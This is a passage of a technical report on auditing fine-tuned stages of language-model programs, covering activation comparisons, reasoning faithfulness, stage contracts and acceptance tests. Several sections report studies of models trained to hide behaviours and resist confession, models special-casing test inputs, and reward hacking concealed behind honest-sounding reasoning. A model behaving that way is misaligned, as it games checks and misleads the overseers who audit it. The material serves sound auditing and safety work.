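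Even by this generous standard, the agent succeeded in only 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many plain-text openings, without the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations were less effective overall, although some helped with particular behaviours. With one, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 through chat alone.

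Audit success depended heavily on how the models were trained. The success rate across tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents. It averaged 22.2% for the hardest group, which was trained on example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A weight step on traces also trains on examples of behaviour, so auditing a fine-tuned stage may be similarly hard.

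A program's auditor still has several advantages. Nobody trains the HotPotQA stages to conceal anything. The auditor may have the training pairs, which were not among the tools in these tests, and can switch the adapter off for comparison. The written role also gives the auditor a specific hypothesis to test. This helps because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. When the agent audited a model that wrote special cases for test inputs, an internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

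### Comparing the model with and without its adapter

The adapter contains the exact difference between the tuned and original weights. An auditor can measure the size of this difference in each layer, but the changes aren't labeled by what they do. They aren't separated by stage either, because all three stages share the adapter. The adapter's effect depends on the input, so it is more useful to compare the activations (the internal numbers a model computes while processing a text) that it produces at each stage.

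Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a simple form of this comparison. They ran the original and tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\big)$$

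Here $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$ in a middle layer, and $N$ is the number of samples. They translated the average difference into a list of related words. They also added a magnified copy of the difference to the tuned model's activations during generation, which made the output resemble the training data. One model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences that never mentioned them, but "cat" and "kitty" still appeared among the words recovered from its activations.

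An AI agent that had these activation results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The developer of a language-model program already knows the broad purpose, so how often the agent identified specific details is a better guide to finding a role shift. The agent identified most of these details for 30% of models with the activation results and 1% without them.

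The traces would probably be fainter in the HotPotQA program. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting on an idea that every training example shares. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially, and tuning on general conversations left few or none. The program's examples all concern Wikipedia questions, but only some contain a remembered answer. The average difference might therefore point to search queries and trivia and miss the shift.

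This method has a further problem with the 2024 adapter, which changes only how strongly each token attends to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the adapter can't change its activations, and the second can attend to only one other token. The first few positions are therefore a poor place to look for this adapter's effects. An auditor could instead compare activations where stage 1 begins its query, using saved inputs from stage 1 alone.

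Internal comparisons can reveal changes that a behavioural test misses. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model. Such a difference is a reason to test a stage further, but it does not establish that the stage behaves badly.

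The table lists what the main methods would need for one adapter shared by several stages.

| Method | How it works | What a shared adapter requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed openings | The auditor writes the first words of an output and the model continues | A different opening for each stage, with the adapter on and off |
| Generated inputs | The model writes the message it would expect to receive | The layout of each stage's prompt, so that it writes typical questions and passages |
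| Sparse autoencoder | A second network splits activations into features that people can label | One trained for the same base model, and inputs from one stage at a time |
| Activation differences | Software subtracts the original model's activations from the tuned model's | Saved inputs sorted by stage, and by whether the output broke the role |
| Distillation into a prompt | GEPA writes instructions that make the untuned model imitate the tuned one | A separate run for each stage |

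Biddulph and Carroll suggest using the last method to understand a model already trained with reinforcement learning. GEPA wrote better prompts when they showed it examples of the trained model's outputs. For stage 1, the method might produce a written rule about guessing the answer first. But in two of their three tasks, no prompt matched the reward reached with reinforcement learning, so a prompt may describe only part of what an adapter does.

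### Whether a stage's reasoning still counts as evidence

An auditor might look for the cause of a role shift in the reasoning that each stage writes before its output. How useful that reasoning is depends on what the auditor wants from it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely written reasoning reflects the factors that shaped an answer, from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour from it. Reasoning that only partly explains an output can still help an auditor detect a behaviour, for example by mentioning the Key deer before a query that should not depend on the deer.

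The outcome filter does not directly select against such mentions. If runs that mention a remembered answer succeed as often as runs that use one silently, filtering does not change the ratio between them.

But the filter doesn't require the reasoning to match the output either. The Key deer run passed even though stage 1 reasoned about the area of a deer's ears. After training on enough such examples, a stage might write plausible reasoning regardless of what actually determines its query.

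Experiments with other kinds of training give reason for caution:

- *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for accuracy often made the reasoning of models that process images and text less faithful. Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answer helped, but training could also collapse onto shortcuts.
- Siegel and Turpin, at the company Scale AI, report that models which exploit cues about the rewarded answer often leave this out of their reasoning. They propose training models to admit it.
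- *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied training for shorter reasoning. Faithfulness mostly fell, but the models acknowledged biasing factors about as often as the base model did.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour exploited a flawed reward while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is possibly because ordinary-sounding reasoning incurs little of the penalty, so it stays much the same while the few tokens that carry out the hack change. The result bears on the multi-stage version of GRPO used by Ziems and colleagues, which includes a penalty of this kind.

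None of these experiments used fine-tuning on outcome-filtered traces, so they don't show how reliable the HotPotQA program's reasoning would be. An auditor can test this directly by editing or truncating the reasoning, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) lists among the established tests. For stage 1, the auditor could take saved reasoning that mentions the Key deer, replace the name with "an unknown deer", and have the model write the query again. If the query still names the Key deer, the model did not get the name from the written reasoning. Running the test with the adapter on and off would show whether fine-tuning had weakened the connection between the reasoning and the query.

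Until someone has done this, a mention of a shortcut should count for much more than the absence of one. Reasoning that names a remembered answer gives the auditor something definite to investigate, whereas reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the stage kept to its role. The auditor can also check factual statements against the saved inputs. For example, if stage 3 writes that a passage defines Foster's rule, the auditor can look in the trace for a passage that does.

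### Which questions become harder

After a stage is fine-tuned, an auditor can still check what it did in much the same way, by reading the same texts, applying the same role tests and counting the same violations. If the fine-tuning is stored in an unmerged adapter, the auditor can also compare the stage with and without it more cleanly, because switching the adapter off leaves the prompts and code unchanged.

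Finding the cause of a violation is much harder after fine-tuning. Someone can delete a single worked example from a prompt, but an adapter combines the effects of hundreds of traces from three stages. The training pairs can suggest a cause, but confirming it usually requires retraining.

An auditor also has a harder time predicting what a stage will do on untested inputs, although reading worked examples was never a dependable way to do that. How much the auditor loses here depends on the prompt optimizer. If GEPA wrote an instruction that openly describes a shortcut, removing that instruction from the running program hides a valuable clue. If random search chose three examples, their meaning was uncertain from the start, and the auditor mainly loses the ability to take one out and see what changes.

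## Running the alternation so that it can be checked and undone

A weight step is much easier to undo if the developer prepares before training, because old prompts, full traces and unbiased limits are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The table gives a procedure for P→W→P, with rough costs for the three-stage HotPotQA program. None of the studies described so far tested the whole procedure, and some steps are based only on reasoning.

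| Step | Extra cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write each role as a testable contract | A few hours of work | A survey of agent software shows that contracts are often incomplete |
| 2. Add stage checks to the outcome filter | Code for the checks, and some lost traces | Case studies of prompt optimization; only reasoning for weight training |
| 3. Decide which behaviour stays in text | Longer prompts or more model calls | Comparisons with fine-tuning on other kinds of task |
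| 4. Choose shared or separate adapters | Up to three training runs instead of one | Mixed results on accuracy, none on roles |
| 5. Save prompts, traces and adapters at every step | Tens of megabytes per step | Reasoning |
| 6. Set acceptance limits before training | About an hour | Reasoning |
| 7. Test the finished program | 2.5 hours for 149 traces, at a minute each | Statistics, if the test inputs are suitable |
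| 8. Release or roll back | Some or all of the gain, after a rollback | Reasoning, and the 2024 scores for the size of the loss |

### Turning a role into a contract

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the contract of a model call into three parts. Pre-conditions limit when the program makes the call and with what inputs, prompt constraints shape the request, and post-conditions limit which replies the program accepts. The paper also grades how firmly the program enforces each constraint. A prompt-only constraint is just a request to the model. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the reply and rejects or repairs a bad one. A capability-bound constraint is one the model lacks the means to break.

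A contract for stage 1 of the HotPotQA program could look like this:

| Constraint | Enforcement |
|---|---|
| The stage sees only the question | Capability-bound, because the code passes it nothing else |
| It writes one short query | Code-checked |
| It adds no names that are missing from the question | Code-checked, with a person reviewing doubtful cases |
| It does not search for a remembered answer | Code-checked in training, prompt-only in use |

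The last constraint changes grade because the code can compare a query with the reference answer only while it has one.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 model calls in 40 popular open-source agent programs. The programs checked something both before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of the calls met their whole expected contract. One program asked a model whether a topic was appropriate and requested "Yes." or "No.", but rejected the topic only if the reply began with "No", so a lowercase "no" counted as approval. The researchers tested 60 suspected weaknesses and triggered 38. In each of the 38 cases, a small code change that enforced the missing constraint stopped the failure. The survey did not involve tuning, and a language model produced the expected contracts, which the researchers then reviewed, but the results are still good evidence that having some checks is not enough.

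The developer should write the contract based on the program's purpose, before reading any tuned outputs. Similarly, Weng and colleagues did not show the code to the model that wrote the expected contracts, because someone who reads an implementation first tends to copy its omissions. The contract should also stay the same when the prompts change. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* makes this point about DSPy signatures, which stay fixed while an optimizer replaces the wording around them.

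### Adding stage checks to the filter

With stage checks, the outcome filter keeps a trace only if

$$\mu(\Phi(x),m)\ge\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad c_i(q_i,o_i)=1\ \text{for every stage } i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the output $o_i$ of stage $i$ meets its contract for the input $q_i$. DSPy lets a metric receive the trace as well as the final answer, so the checks can go there. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) used stage-level constraints to make a program retry bad outputs and to select better worked examples. It reports substantial gains on four case studies, both in meeting the constraints and in the final task. This supports using checks in the prompt steps, but nobody has shown that they prevent role shifts in the weight step.

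A check can help even if it misses some violations. Suppose again that queries with a remembered answer succeed 60% of the time and others 30%. If the check wrongly removes no good traces, the share $d$ of successful shortcut traces that it has to catch to stop the shortcut from spreading is

$$d\ge 1-\frac{s_{\text{on}}}{s_{\text{off}}}=1-\frac{0.3}{0.6}=50\%$$

In the earlier example, a check that catches 80% of the traces that use the shortcut would remove 48 of the 330 successful traces. This would reduce the shortcut's share of the training traces from 18% to 4%.

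The check should cover the reasoning as well as the query, because Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can pass on a habit that the outputs don't show. Repeated rounds will also favour any violation the check misses. Stage 1 might learn to search for "tiny endangered deer of southern Florida", which relies on the remembered answer without naming it. The developer should therefore reserve at least one check for the final test.

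### Optimas: a learned score for each stage

Handwritten checks only pass or fail an output. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, instead learn a numerical score for each component, which they call a local reward. They collect the training data for component $k$ as follows:

1. Run the program up to that component and save its input, $x_k$.
2. Sample two different outputs.
3. Run the rest of the program from each output and estimate the final score it leads to.
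4. Label the output with the higher estimate $y_k^+$ and the other $y_k^-$.

The local reward $r_k$ then learns to give the better output a higher score, by minimizing

$$L_k=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_k(x_k,y_k^+)-r_k(x_k,y_k^-)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. One Llama 3 8B model computes all the local rewards, with a small separate output layer for each component.

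Optimas compares two searches that start from the same question and passages, so what stage 1 did doesn't favor either search. Reinforcement learning on the whole program's score doesn't hold these inputs fixed.

In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and optimizes it against its local reward. It ranks candidate prompts by their average reward, trains weights by reinforcement learning, and samples settings such as the choice of model according to their rewards. It keeps the change only if the whole program scores higher on a small validation set (20 examples in the experiments).

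A change to one component can make the local rewards for the other components inaccurate. For example, stage 3 might get better at using long passages, which would change what counts as a good query. So after each accepted change, Optimas collects a small batch of new comparisons, mixes them with old ones and trains the local rewards a little further.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five programs. They ran DSPy's MIPRO optimizer on instructions only, without worked examples, and gave it a similar number of program runs.

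| Task and measure | Untuned | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 (reinforcement learning) | 24.2 |
| PubMedQA medical questions, accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 (choosing models) | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime biomedical search, rank score | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| HotPotQA, word overlap with the answer (F1) | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| BigCodeBench programming, pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

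Optimas was the only method that improved all five programs. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best baseline, but on two tasks they did not compare Optimas with the highest baseline score in their table. Using the highest baseline score for every task lowers the average gain to 10.6%.

The output with the higher expected final score received the higher local reward 78% of the time, while GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance at picking that output. This is good evidence that a learned score can measure a component's contribution more accurately than a general-purpose judge.

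The evidence for weight training is much weaker. Only the Amazon program had trainable weights, in two 1.5-billion-parameter models. It gained 3 points on 99 test cases, or about three cases. Tuning it took the equivalent of 313 full runs and about six GPU-hours.

The HotPotQA result also needs repeating. In a side experiment on that task, the program scored an F1 of 28.2% with what appear to be the standard settings, lower than the 33.8% the untuned program scored in the main comparison. That experiment may have used a shorter optimization.

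### Why a local reward can still favour a role shift

A local reward measures how much an output helps the whole program, which is different from how well the stage does its job. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ideal local reward rises in step with the expected final score:

$$r_k(x_k,y_k)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x_k,y_k\big],\qquad \alpha>0$$

Here $R$ is the program's final score. With the success rates above, a query with a remembered answer gets $0.3\alpha$ more reward than an ordinary query. With a more accurate local reward, the shortcut would score higher more consistently.

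Wu and colleagues give a mild example of a reward following the metric. One local reward came to score short outputs higher, which they attribute to F1's penalty on extra words, and the optimizer then wrote a prompt that explicitly limited the component's output length. Short outputs suit a final answer, but favoring them could make a stage that writes notes for another stage leave out evidence.

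A developer could combine Optimas with the contract by labelling any output that violates the contract as the worse of its pair, regardless of the final score that output leads to. The rule for accepting a change would also have to include the contract. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would work only as well as the checks that detect violations.

### Keeping what the program learns readable

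Before training any weights, the developer should ask whether changes to text alone could provide enough of the gain. The simplest option is to stop after prompt optimization (P). On HotPotQA in 2024, this scored at most 3.8 points lower than P→W→P. Several newer methods turn traces into text or code that a person can edit.

*Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) distils traces into instructions. A teacher model receives each training example with its correct label, explains the label, and writes a general rule. Software groups similar rules, and a stronger model merges each group. The student model then applies the rules to the training data, and the stronger model revises them using the student's mistakes.

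The resulting rules can be shortcuts, but they are visible. Under one rule for judging contracts, a ban on reverse engineering is "NotMentioned" if certain keywords are absent. A lawyer could see at once that this rule will fail on a contract that words the ban differently.

*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) compares a teacher's and a student's traces on the same tasks. An analyst model writes up to three lessons per pair of traces, covering what the student did differently and what both did well. Another model call merges the lessons into one document, which the student reads each time it is used. Processing 99 spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28, not counting the original runs.

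In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) turned a teacher's traces into a program. A frontier model wrote 37 small operations based on recurring parts of the traces. Each operation calls a fixed 8-billion-parameter model and has a set output format, a code check and a fallback for outputs that fail the check. A search then combined these operations with rules taken from the traces. The finished program either plans the student's actions or checks them before they take effect.

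All three papers compare their method with fine-tuning. The table shows percentages, with macro-F1 for the first two rows and task success or accuracy for the rest. The D-Skill row gives the range for fine-tuning on actions and reasoning over passes two to five.

| Method, student and task | Fine-tuned | Readable version |
|---|---|---|
| Badhe and Shah, Gemma-3 4B, contracts | 76 | 83 |
| Badhe and Shah, Gemma-3 4B, types of stereotype | 89 | 90 |
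| Badhe and Shah, Gemma-3 4B, logic questions | 67 | 70 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, spreadsheets | 61.5–72.3 | 71.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, household tasks | 83.6–86.6 | 84.2 |
| Bhat and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Super, telecom support | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| Bhat and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Super, retail support | 86.0 | 79.8 |
| Bhat and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Super, finding tools | 56.8 | 54.7 |

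Readable methods mostly matched fine-tuning, and the telecom result is far better, although a handwritten version of that program contributed to it. With another student, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the handwritten version raised the score from 47.4% to 68.4%, and the search then raised it to 94.4%. Most of Bhat and colleagues' other scores come from single runs, so they treat differences of a few points as unresolved. Their program also used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much computation per task as the untreated student.

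All three methods relied on a stronger model, whereas the 2024 alternation used only the program's own, so these results don't show that a program could do as well by writing down lessons from its own traces. When Yuan and colleagues had the student analyse the chess traces itself, the skill document closed 39% to 48% of the gap to the teacher, compared with 88% when a stronger model wrote it. *ClawTrace* (2026) cites a benchmark on which curated skill documents raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points but worsened performance on 16 of 84 tasks. Self-generated documents gave no benefit on average.

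### What to put in the weights, and what to save

Prohibitions, policies and facts that may change should stay in text or code, where someone can correct them without retraining. Fine-tuning suits behavior that is hard to put into words, such as how to phrase queries for a particular retriever. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a document can transfer only what instructions can express and the student model can carry out.

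Serving costs may still be a reason to train a behaviour into the weights. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains an adapter to reproduce what a model does after reading a skill document, so that later calls can omit the document. This again replaces a prompt with weights, but the document remains as a description of what the adapter should do. A developer can test the adapter against that description, although the adapter may have learned other things as well.

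A stage with a serious prohibition should have its own adapter. This makes the stage's training easier to undo, but does not by itself keep the stage in its role. Stages that pose little risk can share an adapter.

At every step, the developer should save:

- the complete prompts, including worked examples
- every trace, successful or not, with the full prompt that produced it
- the training pairs after prompt replacement
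- the unmerged adapter and the exact version of the base model
- the metric, the checks and the random seeds

An adapter with 14 million parameters takes about 28 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so storage is rarely a reason not to save one. *SKILL-KD* (2026) stores the reason for each learned instruction and links the instruction to the traces it came from. Doing the same for prompts would help an auditor find where a rule came from.

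### Setting limits before training

The developer should set the acceptance limits before seeing the new score, because a large gain makes it tempting to excuse a role shift. A relative limit suits behavior that the untuned program already shows. For example, stage 1 might be allowed to use remembered answers no more often than it did in the untuned program. Violations that should almost never happen need an absolute limit.

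Each constraint also needs its own limit, because an average over all the checks could hide a failure in one of them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* gives an example report on a program that summarizes support tickets, before and after a change of model. The share of outputs in the right format fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%, but the new model rated nine of the most urgent tickets as less urgent.

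Suppose the developer decides to reject a stage that breaks its role in 2% of runs or more. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent traces is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out 2% at 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

$$0.98^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.98}=148.3$$

So 149 traces with no violation are enough. They should come from 149 different inputs that the tuning did not use, because repeated runs on one question are not independent evidence. The calculation also holds only if the reviewer notices every violation. A reviewer who catches only 80% of them would need 186 clean traces.

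The test can also fail an acceptable stage. A stage with a true violation rate of 0.5%, well inside the limit, would show at least one violation in 149 traces more than half the time. A developer who wants to allow one violation should decide this in advance and inspect 236 traces. Adding traces after a violation appears and then applying the original rule would weaken the guarantee.

### When a violation is rare but harmful

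The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm each failure causes. If a program like PAPILLON handles 100,000 requests a month and its second stage adds a needless introduction to 2% of replies, 2,000 users read an extra sentence. The developer could reasonably release the program after 149 clean traces. But if the first stage sends a bank account number to the external model in 2% of requests, it leaks 2,000 a month, and 149 clean traces are far too few to justify release.

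| Rate to rule out | Violations per month at that rate | Clean traces needed | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 149 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | 499 hours |

Reading 30,000 ordinary traces is impractical, and most of them would be irrelevant to this violation. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains an account number and the first stage leaks half of these numbers, which means 50 leaks a month. A random sample of 149 requests would have an 86% chance of containing no account numbers and only a 7% chance of including a leak.

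The developer should instead test 149 requests that contain account numbers. A stage that leaks half of them would fail almost immediately. If all 149 were clean, the developer could rule out a leak rate of 2% or more among such requests, which would mean two leaks a month. This is a stronger result than 29,956 ordinary traces would give, if the test requests resemble real ones and the estimate of one in 1,000 is right.

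Targeted tests find only problems that someone thought to look for, and few developers would have guessed the fishing-trip trigger in Dubiński and colleagues' recipe experiment. A random sample is still useful for finding unexpected problems that are more common.

Account numbers have a recognizable format, so code is better than either kind of sample for catching them. The program can block any request that contains one, and reviewers can spend their time on private details that code can't recognize.

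### Releasing the program or going back

DSPy chooses a version by validation score alone, so the developer should check its saved candidates from highest score to lowest and take the first one that passes every limit. Each extra candidate checked raises the chance that one passes by luck. If four versions each had a true violation rate of 2% and each was tested on a separate set of 149 traces, the chance that at least one would pass is about 18%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version on a fresh sample before release.

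After a failed test, the developer can sometimes undo part of the tuning instead of going back to the untuned program. If one stage has its own adapter, the developer can switch that adapter off and retest the whole program. Otherwise, the developer should restore an earlier version's prompts and adapter together, because later prompts can bring the shift back.

The checks can also keep running after release. *Forethought* (2026) describes a system that checks each step's output against its contract and logs the result. If the output fails, the system retries, uses a fallback or stops. In a language-model program, the fallback could be the same stage with its adapter off and its original prompt restored. This requires one extra model call per detected violation, and the log shows how often the tuned stage fails its contract on real inputs.
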